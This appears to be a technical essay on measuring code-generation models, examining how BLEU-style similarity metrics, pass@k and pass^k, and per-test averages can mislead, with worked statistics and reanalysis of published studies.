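Programs vary widely in length, more than news sentences do, and a word-weighted average gives a 300-token program fifteen times the weight of a 20-token one. Suppose a benchmark has nine tasks with 20-token references and one with a 300-token reference. A model that solves the nine short tasks and writes 300 unrelated tokens for the long one has a pass rate of 90% and a corpus BLEU of 35.8. A model that solves only the long task, with unrelated tokens for the rest, has a pass rate of 10% and a corpus BLEU of 64.2. In practice, even unrelated programs share brackets and commas, so both scores would be higher, but the long program would still supply more than 60% of the n-grams.

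Real test sets can be this uneven. For *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) collected 400 Python classes (bundles of data and the functions that work on them) from open-source projects. The 200 newer classes average 188 lines, with a standard deviation of 287, so a few very long classes would largely determine corpus BLEU on such a set.

### Pass rates hide the same difference

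Replacing BLEU with tests removes the score-to-correctness curve, but the scores are still averaged over tasks. One model might have a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while another always solves the same 30% of tasks and no others. Both have a pass@1 of 30%. With ten attempts per task, the first model solves a task at least once with probability $1 - 0.7^{10}$, so its pass@10 is 97%, while the second model's is still 30%. The order reverses for pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. The first model's pass^10 is $0.3^{10}$, about six in a million, while the second model's is 30%.

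Which model is better depends on the use. A developer with a good set of tests can run the first model ten times and keep whatever passes. Without tests, the developer would have to read all ten programs, and the second model has an advantage because the developer can learn which tasks to give it.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the general formula. If p is the model's chance of solving a task in one attempt and $\mathcal{P}(p)$ describes how these chances vary over the tasks, then

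$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \int_0^1 (1-p)^k \, \mathcal{P}(p) \, dp$$

The probability of at least one success in k attempts is a concave function of p, so by Jensen's inequality, pass@k for a given pass@1 is highest when all tasks are equally hard. The probability of k successes in a row, $p^k$, is convex, so pass^k is lowest in that case. A wider spread of difficulty at the same pass@1 means a lower pass@k and a higher pass^k.

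OpenAI's Codex was much more likely to solve some HumanEval tasks than others. Chen and colleagues report that it solved 28.8% of the tasks with one sample and 70.2% with 100 samples per task (72.3% in their results table). If every task had been equally hard, 100 samples would have solved practically all of them. Chen and colleagues show three of the tasks, on which a single sample passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 samples, the first two are nearly certain to be solved, but the third has only a 39% chance.

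The two Codex figures may come from different temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's sampling is. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for a smaller Codex model was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, but a figure caption in the same paper gives 0.8 for all samples. A higher temperature makes samples more varied, which helps when only one of them has to work, so pass@1 at the temperature that gave the 70.2% could be lower than 28.8%. But if all tasks were equally hard, a pass@100 of 70.2% would imply a pass@1 of only about 1.2%.

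Later work on agents, which run commands and edit files over many steps, found the same thing. *SWE-agent* (2024) describes six runs of an agent with GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of real software issues. Each run solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the issues, but the solved issues changed from run to run, and the agent solved 32.7% at least once. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using models that included DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2, both with downloadable weights. The table shows the measured figures between the two extremes, starting from each model's own pass@1.

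| Model | Measure | If all tasks were equally hard | Measured | If it always solved the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | pass@10 | 96.7% | 46.8% | 28.8% |
| SWE-agent with GPT-4 | pass@6 | 69.5% | 32.7% | 17.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | pass@5 | 87.9% | 52.9% | 34.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview | pass^5 | 0.5% | 15.5% | 34.4% |
| Devstral-2 | pass@5 | 99.4% | 76.2% | 63.5% |
| Devstral-2 | pass^5 | 10.3% | 49.1% | 63.5% |

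None of these systems is close to the equal-difficulty case or matches the all-or-nothing case, and pass@1 alone isn't enough to work out the measured column.

The hardest tasks matter most when k is large. For a single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with k. Over a set of tasks whose success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that every attempt fails is $\int_0^1 (1-p)^k dp = 1/(k+1)$. After ten attempts, that leaves 9% of the tasks unsolved, compared with 0.1% if every task had a 50% chance. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves a general version, in which the average failure chance declines as a power law in k if and only if the distribution of success chances follows a power law near zero. So at large k, the growth of pass@k mostly measures how many tasks the model almost never solves.

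Many tasks can sit in that region, even easy ones. In *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 programs from a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, for each problem in a version of APPS. All 16 failed on 59.6% of the problems labelled "introductory". That does not prove the model cannot solve them, since 16 attempts at a problem with a 17% chance of success would all fail about one time in 20.

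Pass@k also assumes that someone can tell which attempt is right. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions. It solved 37.7% of the tasks with one sample and 77.5% when they used the tests to pick the best of 100. When they instead picked the sample the model gave the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain from repeated attempts depended on having the tests.

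### The share of tests passed

Some benchmarks also average over the tests within each task. For APPS, Hendrycks and colleagues report the average share of tests passed, which they call the test case average, and the share of problems on which every test passes, which they call strict accuracy. The share of tests passed is another score with a curve, in this case a step from zero for any share below 100% to one at 100%. Two models can therefore both have a test case average of 50% when one solves no problems, because it passes half the tests on each, and the other solves half the problems and passes no tests on the rest.

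The two measures ranked GPT-Neo 2.7B and GPT-2 1.5B differently on the APPS interview problems. GPT-Neo passed more of the tests (9.85% against 9.11%), but GPT-2, a smaller model that Hendrycks and colleagues had trained further on code from GitHub, solved more of the problems (0.70% against 0.57%). With 3,000 interview problems, that is about 21 solved against 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When each model gets five attempts per problem, GPT-2 leads on both measures, passing 13.84% of the tests against 13.19% and solving about 31 problems against 24. The example shows that the measures can disagree, but it isn't good evidence that GPT-2 was better at programming.

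Hendrycks and colleagues reported the average anyway because strict accuracy can obscure progress while models solve almost no problems. They expected that later work might drop the average once models had improved. Chen and colleagues dropped it the same year and reported only strict accuracy, arguing that the average only reduced noise.

The mean share of tests passed is still in use, sometimes under a confusing name. Rahman and colleagues report that seven models reach 25 to 34% "correctness" on their real-world classes, against 84 to 89% on an older set of hand-written ones. These figures are the mean share of tests passed per class, so the share of classes that passed every test cannot be higher and may be much lower. Their comparison is more careful than these averages suggest, because they also test whether the distributions of per-class results differ and compare the pooled counts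 of passed and failed tests. The large gap between real and hand-written classes appeared with both methods. For the model GPT-OSS, a small difference between older and newer real-world classes was significant in the per-class results but not in the pooled counts.

Averages over tests can also show a difference that strict accuracy misses. In *Is there a future for models in the LLM era?*, Calamo, Mecella and Snoeck (2026) had agents rebuild eight business applications, once from old code and once from a formal model of each application. The agents passed 65.75% of the tests when they started from old code and 96.33% when they started from a model, but either way only three of the eight applications passed every test. Anyone who had to finish the work would rather have the applications built from models, because four of the five that failed any tests failed between two and six. One application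 built from old code passed only 46 of its 229 tests.

The 65.75% is a pooled figure, so applications with more tests count more. The mean of the eight separate rates is 76.1%, although the paper's table prints 88.56%. Using the 76.1% mean, the formal model's advantage is 21 points, rather than the 8.5 implied by the printed averages.

Calamo and colleagues also report pass^k, and their calculation shows the problem with having only an average. They ran each of eight applications once per setting and computed pass^5 as $(3/8)^5$, or 0.74%, which they read as the chance that five attempts at the same application all succeed. But the formula is meant for repeated attempts at one task, so applying it to one attempt at each of eight applications is right only if all eight are equally hard. If the agents could always build the three that passed and never the other five, pass^5 would be 37.5%.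 One run per application is not enough to tell these cases apart. Their pass@5 of 98.2% is also impossible, because with a pass@1 of 37.5%, pass@5 is highest when all applications are equally hard, and even then it is only 90.5%.

### Statistics that keep the information

For match-based metrics, the simplest remedy is to publish the distribution of scores, as a histogram or a few percentiles, so that readers can easily tell model A from model B. Where tests exist, the share of fully correct programs should be reported too, since models C and D have identical distributions but different pass rates. Where programs vary in length, both mean sentence BLEU and corpus BLEU should be reported, because a large gap between them suggests that long programs or zero scores are strongly affecting one of them.

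Tests call for repeated runs and a count of successes per task. Given c successes in m runs, Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k for a task as the chance that k runs picked at random from the m include a success:

$$1 - \binom{m-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

Bjarnason and colleagues use the matching estimate for pass^k, $\binom{c}{k} / \binom{m}{k}$. For a task that an agent solved in three of ten runs, pass@5 is 92% and pass^5 is zero. Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$, which gives 83% here, is a biased way to estimate pass@k. The bias again comes from Jensen's inequality, because the observed rate varies by chance around the true one and the formula is concave in p. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting pass@1, pass@k and pass^k together. Reporting the count c for every task would be even better, because all three can be calculated from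 these counts.

Partial scores vary between runs too. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in business software, includes an expense task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 all three times. With only one run each, any of the three could have come out at the bottom.

A comparison of two models should record which tasks each one solved, because the same two pass rates can come from different patterns of results. Say one model solves 250 of 500 tasks (50%) and another solves 265 (53%). If the second solves everything the first does plus 15 more, chance is a poor explanation, because all 15 differences favor the second model. If instead the second solves 115 tasks that the first fails, and fails 100 that the first solves, the net gain is still 15, but chance alone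 would often produce it. The models are then also good at different things, and together they solve 365 tasks.

Corpus BLEU has no per-task differences to add up, so Evtikhiev and colleagues used a paired bootstrap. They drew 1,000 new test sets from the original one, with some tasks repeated and others missing, and recomputed both models' corpus scores on each set. If one model wins in more than 95% of the draws, its lead is probably not an accident of which tasks were in the original set. Papineni and colleagues had also made a paired comparison in their original report. They compared neighbouring systems across the 20 blocks and found that even the closest pair, 8.3 against 9.3 on the 0 to 100 scale, differed by more than chance would explain. Code researchers adopted BLEU without making such comparisons a habit, and Evtikhiev and colleagues note that papers rarely test whether a claimed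 gain from 29 to 30 is significant.

A paired bootstrap over tasks, with one program per task, does not separate sampling luck from ability, which takes more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each configuration ten times and found that pass@1 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best run and the worst. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. With the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, they calculate that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs per agent, and a one-point gain takes 36.

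## Experiments with deliberately altered programs

Researchers can go beyond single examples by altering many programs. They choose an edit with a known effect on either the score or the program's behavior, then measure its effect on the other. In one such experiment, researchers damaged the code while holding BLEU constant.

### Why reordering leaves BLEU unchanged

The idea for these experiments comes from machine translation. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, pointed out that BLEU checks the order of tokens only inside an n-gram. If two neighbouring tokens of the candidate never appear side by side in the reference, no n-gram that contains both can match. One can therefore cut the candidate at every such point and rearrange the pieces without losing a match. The length doesn't change either, so BLEU stays the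 same, or rises slightly if joining two pieces creates a new match.

*Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?* (Tran, Tran and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the reference `A B C D` and the candidates `A B E C D` and `C D E A B`. Both candidates match the reference on four of five 1-grams, two of four 2-grams and no 3-grams or 4-grams. Their BLEU scores are therefore equal, at 0 if each letter is a single token and above 0 if each stands for several tokens. Suppose `A B` opens a file, `E` reads it and `C D` closes it. The first candidate works, but the second closes the file before opening it. ROUGE-L reflects the difference in order, giving the first candidate 88.9 and the second 44.4.

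A candidate with k tokens and b matching 2-grams falls into k − b pieces, which can stand in (k − b)! orders. For an 18-token sentence with 10 matching 2-grams, that makes 40,320 orders, and for some outputs of a 2005 translation system Callison-Burch and colleagues counted more than $10^{73}$. The number shrinks quickly as the candidate approaches the reference, and an exact copy is a single piece. A program with one wrong token in the middle has three pieces and six orders. The defective `bitcount` from QuixBugs is such a program, and one of its six orders is:

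```
n - 1 count += 1 return count ^= def bitcount(n): count = 0 while n: n
```

This is not a valid program, but its BLEU is 87.3, the same as that of the version that merely loops forever.

### A translator made worse at the same BLEU

Tran and colleagues altered the output of software that translates Java methods into C#. They collected 34,209 methods from nine open-source projects whose developers had ported the code by hand, so every method had a human-written reference. They started with mppSMT, a translator that handles each syntactic unit of a method separately and then joins the results. They then reordered phrases in its output to create an artificial second translator, p-mppSMT, with the same average BLEU.

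A developer with more than eight years of experience in both languages graded each system's translations of 375 randomly chosen methods, from 0 for useless code to 4 for code that does the same as the reference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean grade was 0.88 for mppSMT and 0.62 for the permuted version. The gap is too large to be due to chance (p ≈ $10^{-85}$), but its exact size is less certain. Elsewhere, the paper gives mppSMT a mean of 0.914, and Tran and colleagues call the gap nearly two grades, although 0.26 on this scale is about one grade.

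One of the methods, `IsSimilar`, checks whether any item in a list starts with a given name. The reference loops over the items directly, while mppSMT's translation uses an index. The translation is correct and got the highest grade, but its BLEU was only 40, partly because the tokenizer treated `IsSimilar(` as one token and the reference had a space before the bracket. The permuted version has the same BLEU but can't compile. It begins `public bool } String name )`, its loop header is a jumble of brackets and operators, and the method's name comes at the end, after the last `return`.

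The permuted output probably kept a mean as high as 0.62 because many of mppSMT's translations were close to their references and left few or no pieces to reorder.

The experiment disproves the claim that two systems with equal BLEU must be equally good. It's weaker evidence of a problem in real systems, because no translator writes text like the garbled `IsSimilar` and a compiler would reject it. RUBY, the metric Tran and colleagues propose in the same paper, also separated the two systems. It scored them 0.258 apart, and the developer scored them 0.268 apart. That was an easy test for RUBY, since shuffling the code disturbs everything it compares. But a milder version of the problem occurred in real output. Another translator, lpSMT, put the opening brace of a constructor's body in the middle of an argument list. The result doesn't compile, but its BLEU was 67.3.

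### Edits that keep or change what a program does

A harder test uses edited programs that still look like normal code. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024), in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, built one from MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python tasks. Some of their edits preserve what a program does:

- renaming its most common variable;
- inserting code that never runs;
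- swapping the two sides of a comparison, so that `a > b` becomes `b < a`;
- turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or the reverse.

Other edits change what the program does by replacing one operator or constant with its opposite, such as `+` with `-`, `==` with `!=`, `and` with `or`, or `True` with `False`. Maveli and colleagues also paired programs with solutions to unrelated tasks. A metric that tracked behaviour would score every edit that preserves behaviour above every edit that changes it and every unrelated pair.

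They measured this with average precision. To calculate it, one sorts the pairs from highest score to lowest, finds the percentage of pairs up to each preserving pair that are preserving, and averages those percentages. A perfect ordering gets 100, and a random one gets about 42 here because 1,860 of the 4,415 test pairs are preserving. BLEU got 48.5, CrystalBLEU 48.4 and CodeBLEU 50.7. The best match-based metric was ChrF, with 55.3.

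Even this small lead over chance seems to come from the unrelated programs, which are easy to tell apart. They make up 1,705 of the 2,555 pairs that are not equivalent, and the other 850 have a flipped operator or constant. A metric that ranked all the flipped programs first, then the edits that preserve behaviour, and the unrelated programs last would have an average precision of about 47, and BLEU did about as well as that. The score distributions fit this reading, since scores for altered programs peak above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

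Maveli and colleagues did not check that the edited programs compile, and flipping an operator sometimes leaves a program's behavior unchanged, so a few of their labels may be wrong. But the text of the programs contained enough information to judge equivalence much better. When they asked the language model Qwen2.5-Coder 32B whether two programs were equivalent, its average precision was 85.2. StarCoder2 15B's average precision rose from 50.8 to 97.8 when the question included one example of each kind of edit, though the examples may have shown the model which edits to look for.

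Running the programs gives more reliable labels. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, Dristi and Dwyer (2025) ran both programs of each pair on 1,000 to 2,000 generated inputs and measured functional similarity as the share of matching outputs. They measured surface similarity as the average of a text comparison and a syntax-tree comparison. Their opening example is a function that checks for palindromes by comparing characters from both ends of a text. Changing its `!=` to `==` breaks it, but the broken version still has a surface similarity of 0.99 to the original. A correct one-line version that reverses the text has a surface similarity of only 0.48. Dristi and Dwyer give the broken pair a functional similarity of zero, which is slightly too low, because both functions correctly reject `abc`.

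They also took 1,000 pairs of slow and fast programs that do the same thing. If a metric measured only behaviour, its scores for these pairs would not depend on how similar the programs look. CodeBLEU's scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with surface similarity, and CrystalBLEU's had 0.59. Some of CodeBLEU's correlation is expected, because it compares text and syntax trees, but it still ranked correct programs largely by how similar they looked.

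### What CrystalBLEU removes

Aryaz Eghbali and Michael Pradel proposed a narrower fix in *CrystalBLEU* (2022). To find the n-grams that unrelated programs share, their software counts all n-grams of length 1 to 4 in a body of code and takes the 500 most frequent. It leaves these out of both the matches and the totals.

Most of the matches in the irrelevant `set(['a','b','b'])` snippet were punctuation. Without the punctuation, two of four tokens match, and the 1-gram precision falls from 88% to 50%. How much the filter removes depends on the length of the list, which is not always 500. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) uses 50, as do Dristi and Dwyer, who found that even this shorter list often left no overlap and gave a score of zero.

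Eghbali and Pradel measured the improvement with a ratio they call distinguishability, the mean score of pairs of programs that do the same thing divided by the mean score of pairs that do not. Their equivalent pairs were solutions to the same problem on a programming site that had passed the site's tests, and their other pairs were solutions to different problems. On these data, Zhou and colleagues report a ratio for CrystalBLEU of 5.96 in Java and 6.94 in C++. Their own metric, CodeBERTScore, which compares tokens using a language model's numerical representations of them, scored 9.56 and 9.13.

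The ratio depends on a metric's scale as well as on how well it separates the pairs. If a metric gave 0.89 to every equivalent pair and 0.71 to every other pair, its ratio would be 1.25. Raising all the scores to the tenth power would keep the pairs in the same order but increase the ratio to 9.6. Ratios of different metrics are therefore hard to compare, but a ratio below 1 means that the non-equivalent pairs score higher on average.

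Dristi and Dwyer suspected that CrystalBLEU did well because the non-equivalent pairs had little in common. They drew 100 equivalent Python pairs and 100 pairs of solutions to different problems. Then they replaced the second group with pairs of a program and a slightly mutated copy, keeping only mutants whose output differed from the original's on every input. The table gives mean scores over ten repetitions, on a scale of 0 to 100. CodeScore is a language model trained to predict whether code works.

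| Metric | Equivalent pairs | Different problems | Ratio | Mutated copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 49 | 17 | 2.97 | 97 | 0.51 |
| CrystalBLEU | 39 | 5 | 8.60 | 98 | 0.40 |
| CodeBERTScore | 89 | 71 | 1.25 | 99 | 0.90 |
| CodeScore | 59 | 45 | 1.33 | 98 | 0.60 |

CrystalBLEU went from the highest ratio to the lowest, giving a broken copy about two and a half times the score of a working rewrite. This is because its filter removes the overlap that any two Python programs have but keeps the rare n-grams that a mutated copy shares with the original, such as variable names and particular calls. The filter also lowers the scores of equivalent programs written differently, because much of what they share is common syntax.

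### Copied programs and independent ones

CrystalBLEU does better when the task is to recognise code with a common origin. In *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, Ebrahim and Joy (2026) tested metrics on pairs of Java programs. In some pairs, one program was a disguised copy of the other. In the rest, the two programs were written independently for the same task. They sorted the copies into six levels by how heavily the copier had edited them. The table shows how often a copied pair scored higher than an independent pair, where 50% is chance. The BLEU column is the plain n-gram part of CodeBLEU.

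| What the copier changed | BLEU | CodeBLEU | CrystalBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments and layout | 99.2% | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| Names | 91.1% | 97.4% | 93.0% |
| Declarations | 91.2% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| Division into functions | 70.9% | 78.3% | 81.1% |
| Loops and conditions, for equivalent ones | 63.0% | 69.9% | 74.5% |
| Decision logic | 70.8% | 72.4% | 72.7% |

The filter improves on plain BLEU at every level, most where the copier reorganised functions or control structures. But it leaves some boilerplate in. One of the two datasets comes from programming contests, where competitors start from long templates. After the dataset's creators removed those templates by hand, CrystalBLEU's figure for it rose from 77.0% to 88.7%.

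The contest programs had all been accepted as correct, whether copied or not, so this experiment does not compare right programs with wrong ones. It bears on correctness only indirectly, by showing that a restructured program often scores no higher than an independent solution, even when it still does the same thing as the original.

### How often such cases occur

The results of all these experiments depend on the proportions of each kind of pair that the researchers chose. Dristi and Dwyer's full benchmark, LoCaL, has 2,652 mutated programs and 465 optimised ones. They measured how far each metric's score was from the functional similarity. The average error across the four metrics was 0.47 higher than on an existing set of ordinary pairs, an increase of about 158%, which puts it at roughly 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. But the size of this error depends as much on the mix of pairs as on the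 metrics. The mutants make up 85% of the benchmark and agree with their originals on only 9% of inputs on average, so a useless metric that gave every pair a zero would have an error of only about 0.23.

Unlike a model's mistakes, each mutant is a copy of the reference with one small change. A code generator normally doesn't see the reference, so its wrong programs usually differ from it in names and structure as well as in the bug, and they tend to score lower than the mutants. Its correct programs differ in names and structure too, so measuring the score gap between its correct and wrong programs requires scoring and testing programs that models actually wrote.

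## Scores compared with test results, program by program

Chen and colleagues made this comparison for Codex in 2021. They took the programs their 12-billion-parameter model had written for HumanEval at a temperature of 0.8 and computed each program's BLEU score against the task's reference solution. For each task, they plotted the score distributions of the correct and wrong programs, and they printed the plots for four randomly chosen tasks. The two distributions overlap heavily in all four, and the researchers report that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones.

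Chen and colleagues concluded that a better BLEU score may not mean a better rate of correct programs. Their plots are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the scores of correct and wrong programs can overlap heavily even when the score is useful. If the two sets of scores form bell curves of the same width, with the mean for correct programs one standard deviation higher, the curves share 62% of their area. Yet a random correct program still outscores a random wrong one 76% of the time. This percentage is called the AUC, short for "area under the curve". An AUC of 50% means that the score ranks correct programs above wrong ones no better than chance, and 100% means that every correct program scores above every wrong one. Chen and colleagues give no AUC or other measure of the distance between their distributions, and they show only four of the 164 tasks.

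### How to read a correlation with pass or fail

Later studies mostly report correlation coefficients, which are easy to misread when one of the two quantities is a yes or a no. Write 1 for a program that passes and 0 for one that fails. Statisticians call the ordinary correlation between these numbers and the scores the point-biserial correlation, and it equals

$$r = \frac{M_{\text{pass}} - M_{\text{fail}}}{s} \, \sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

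where the two M's are the mean scores of passing and failing programs, s is the standard deviation of all the scores, and π is the share of programs that pass. So r is the gap between the average passing program and the average failing one, multiplied by a factor that is never more than 0.5. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the gap is 5 points. Then r is 0.25 if half the programs pass, 0.15 if a tenth pass and 0.07 if 2% pass. A small r can therefore come from a poor metric or from a test set on which nearly every program fails.

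Rank correlations use only the order of the scores, and ties in the test results limit how high the correlations can be. In Kendall's τ, each pair of programs adds one if the program with the better result also has the higher score and subtracts one if it has the lower score. The total is then divided by the number of pairs. Two programs that both pass or both fail are tied, so their pair adds nothing. If half the programs pass, about half of all pairs are tied, and τ cannot exceed 0.5 even for a metric that scores every correct program above every wrong one. A common variant, τ-b, uses a smaller denominator to allow for ties, but its maximum is still below 1. The maximum of Spearman's coefficient, the ordinary correlation between ranks, is also below 1.

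| Share of programs that pass | Highest possible τ | Highest possible τ-b | Highest possible Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 2% | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

These limits assume that no two programs have the same score. If a correct and a wrong program tie, the metric cannot rank one above the other, and some metrics produce many ties. In *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, Atharva Naik compared the scores of ten models on the same tasks, two models at a time. The two models' answers to a task had the same BLEU 17% of the time and the same CrystalBLEU 48% of the time. At least half of all the answers had a CrystalBLEU of zero.

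### Decompiled programs

A decompiler turns compiled code back into a higher-level language. In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) tested LLM Compiler, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, on this task. They generated 1,024 random C programs with Csmith, a compiler-testing tool. Each program computes a checksum from its intermediate values, so a mistake anywhere is likely to change the result. They compiled every program once without optimization (O0) and once with heavy optimization (O3), and the model translated the assembly code into the LLVM compiler's intermediate language. A translation counted as correct if it compiled, ran and produced the original checksum. The model translated 33% of the programs correctly at O0 and 63% at O3.

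Each translation was scored by comparing the original assembly with the assembly produced by recompiling the model's output. In the table below, BLEU-1 uses only 1-grams, and BLEU-4 is the usual BLEU. The last column converts r into an AUC, assuming that the scores of passing and failing programs follow bell curves with the same spread.

| Setting | Metric | Mean, passing | Mean, failing | r | Approximate AUC |
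|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O0 | BLEU-1 | 81 | 84 | -0.13 | 43% |
| O0 | BLEU-4 | 77 | 77 | -0.03 | 48% |
| O0 | CodeBLEU | 84 | 85 | -0.05 | 47% |
| O3 | BLEU-1 | 71 | 71 | 0.02 | 51% |
| O3 | BLEU-4 | 60 | 57 | 0.18 | 61% |
| O3 | CodeBLEU | 80 | 75 | 0.35 | 72% |

At O0, none of the scores helps identify the correct programs, and the 1-gram score does slightly worse than chance. In the last row, CodeBLEU does carry some information, with an AUC of about 72%, so the paper's abstract goes too far in calling the whole range of correlations negligible. That AUC is still far too low to settle whether any one program works.

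The table leaves out every translation that failed to compile, because there is no recompiled assembly to score. That removes 458 of the 1,024 translations at O0 and 105 at O3. The paper's appendix swaps these two numbers, but the totals add up only as given here. The O0 rows therefore don't show whether a similarity score could identify the worst 45% of the output. The experiment also covers only one run of one model, on random programs that don't look like anything a person would write.

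### Programs with several threads

Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, scored ordinary source code. They asked 23 models to solve 115 Java problems that require several threads, parts of a program that run at the same time. Such programs are hard to test because a bug may appear only when the threads take turns in a particular order, so they used a model checker, Java Pathfinder, which works through the possible orders up to a set limit. A program counted as correct if it compiled and the checker found no error. Of the 2,645 programs, 829 (31%) were correct.

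The CodeBLEU comparison focused on the metric's syntax-tree and data-flow parts. The median correct program scored 53.6. The scores of wrong and correct programs overlapped widely, and some wrong programs scored higher than correct ones.

They also report that the mean score of the passing programs barely differs from the mean of all programs, and conclude that CodeBLEU is only weakly correlated with correctness. But the mean of all programs includes the passing ones, which makes the difference look smaller. With 31% of programs passing, the gap between the passing mean and the overall mean is only 69% of the gap between the passing and failing means.

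Some of the labels are wrong too. The checker looks for faults such as deadlocks, crashes and unsafe access to shared data, but doesn't test whether the program does what the task asked. Two of the researchers read 115 programs that had passed and confirmed 106 of them (92%). Four of the other nine passed the wrong values between threads. Conversely, 23 programs failed because they ran only one thread, although 19 of them were designed for several. If mislabelled programs score no differently from others that deserve the same label, they narrow the gap between the scores of passing and failing programs and make CodeBLEU look less informative than it is.

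### When the tasks differ

Both studies pool programs for different tasks, which can hide a relation between score and correctness or create a false one.

In *Improving ChatGPT Prompt for Code Generation* (2023), Liu, Bao and colleagues had ChatGPT write Java methods from descriptions and translate C# methods into Java, revising the prompts to raise the scores. The best prompts reached nearly the same CodeBLEU on both tasks, 50.2 for writing and 48.8 for translation. Three of the researchers then checked 100 random outputs from each task and voted on whether each one did the same thing as its reference. Only 31 of the written methods did, compared with 59 of the translations. BLEU put the tasks in the wrong order, with 26.9 for writing and 16.8 for translation.

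The 31 may be too harsh, because many of the descriptions were vague. For example, one description asks for "the WS-ReliableMessaging namespace", and its reference returns a variable called `namespaceURI`. A sensible answer could easily differ from the reference.

The scores for written methods also depended partly on the prompts. The reference methods had been stripped of comments and used standard names such as `loc0` and `arg0`, so Liu and colleagues told ChatGPT to write its code the same way. On 100 examples, these instructions raised CodeBLEU from 25.1 to 36.0. A further prompt, which listed the library calls that the reference used, raised it to 44.2. Knowing the right calls might well help ChatGPT write a correct method, but renaming variables does not make a method more correct. Liu and colleagues checked correctness only for the final prompts, so how each step affected it is unknown.

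Pooling easy and hard problems can also create a correlation that doesn't exist within either group. In *PROBE*, the average n-gram score fell from 27 on the easiest problems to 7 on the hardest, and models also solve fewer of the hard ones. In a hypothetical test set, half the problems are easy, with a mean score of 27 and a pass rate of 80%, and half are hard, with a mean score of 7 and a pass rate of 10%. If the scores within each half had a standard deviation of 15 and no relation to correctness, the pooled r would still be 0.39, higher than any value in the decompiler study. On APPS, GPT-Neo's BLEU rose with difficulty while its pass rate fell, so pooling would push the correlation below zero.

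### Comparing answers to the same question

Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested CodeBERTScore on programs that Codex had written for HumanEval in four programming languages. They computed Kendall's τ by comparing only answers to the same question. Their version of τ also drops tied pairs from the denominator, so the limits in the earlier table do not apply to it. Among pairs of one correct and one wrong answer with different scores, (1 + τ)/2 is the share in which the correct answer scores higher. The table gives this share for six of the metrics.

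| Metric | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 74% | 56% | 70% | 62% |
| CodeBLEU | 75% | 59% | 68% | 63% |
| CrystalBLEU | 74% | 52% | 70% | 56% |
| ChrF | 77% | 66% | 70% | 65% |
| METEOR | 78% | 65% | 71% | 66% |
| CodeBERTScore | 78% | 66% | 71% | 66% |

Every figure is above 50%, so all these metrics give some information about correctness, even among answers to the same question. But they make many mistakes. In Python, BLEU ranks the wrong program higher in three of every ten pairs, and in C++ it does little better than chance.

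These results are compatible with the Codex plots. Two bell curves with an AUC of 70% share 71% of their area, so someone looking at the Python scores would see heavy overlap and could easily conclude that BLEU was useless.

The table does not settle which metric is best. Zhou and colleagues averaged three runs, and in Python the standard deviation between runs was about 0.08 to 0.10 in τ, or four to five percentage points in the table. The Python figures differ by at most three points. METEOR, which dates from 2005, does about as well as CodeBERTScore.

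In one of their Java examples, METEOR gives a wrong program a higher score than a correct one. The task is to count how often one string occurs in another, including overlaps, so `aa` occurs three times in `aaaa`. After each match, the correct program moves forward by one character, while the wrong one moves forward by the length of the string it is looking for and so finds only two matches.

### A weaker result for CodeBERTScore

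Naik tested CodeBERTScore again in 2024 and found a lower correlation with test results. Ten models answered 421 Python tasks from HumanEval and MBPP, about 45% of them correctly. The point-biserial correlation with passing the tests was 0.162 for CodeBERTScore, 0.103 for BERTScore (the general-purpose metric that CodeBERTScore adapts), and 0.186 for edit similarity.

The p-value for CodeBERTScore was about $10^{-26}$, which means only that the correlation is very unlikely to be exactly zero. With 4,210 answers, even a weak correlation is statistically significant. On the bell-curve assumption, an r of 0.162 corresponds to an AUC of roughly 59%, well below the 71% from Zhou and colleagues' Python data. The two studies used different models, and Naik pooled all the tasks while Zhou and colleagues compared answers within each task, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributes to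 the gap.

Naik also found that CodeBERTScore and edit similarity rank answers similarly (τ = 0.72). He suggests using CodeBERTScore to estimate the effort needed to turn a program into the reference, not to measure correctness.

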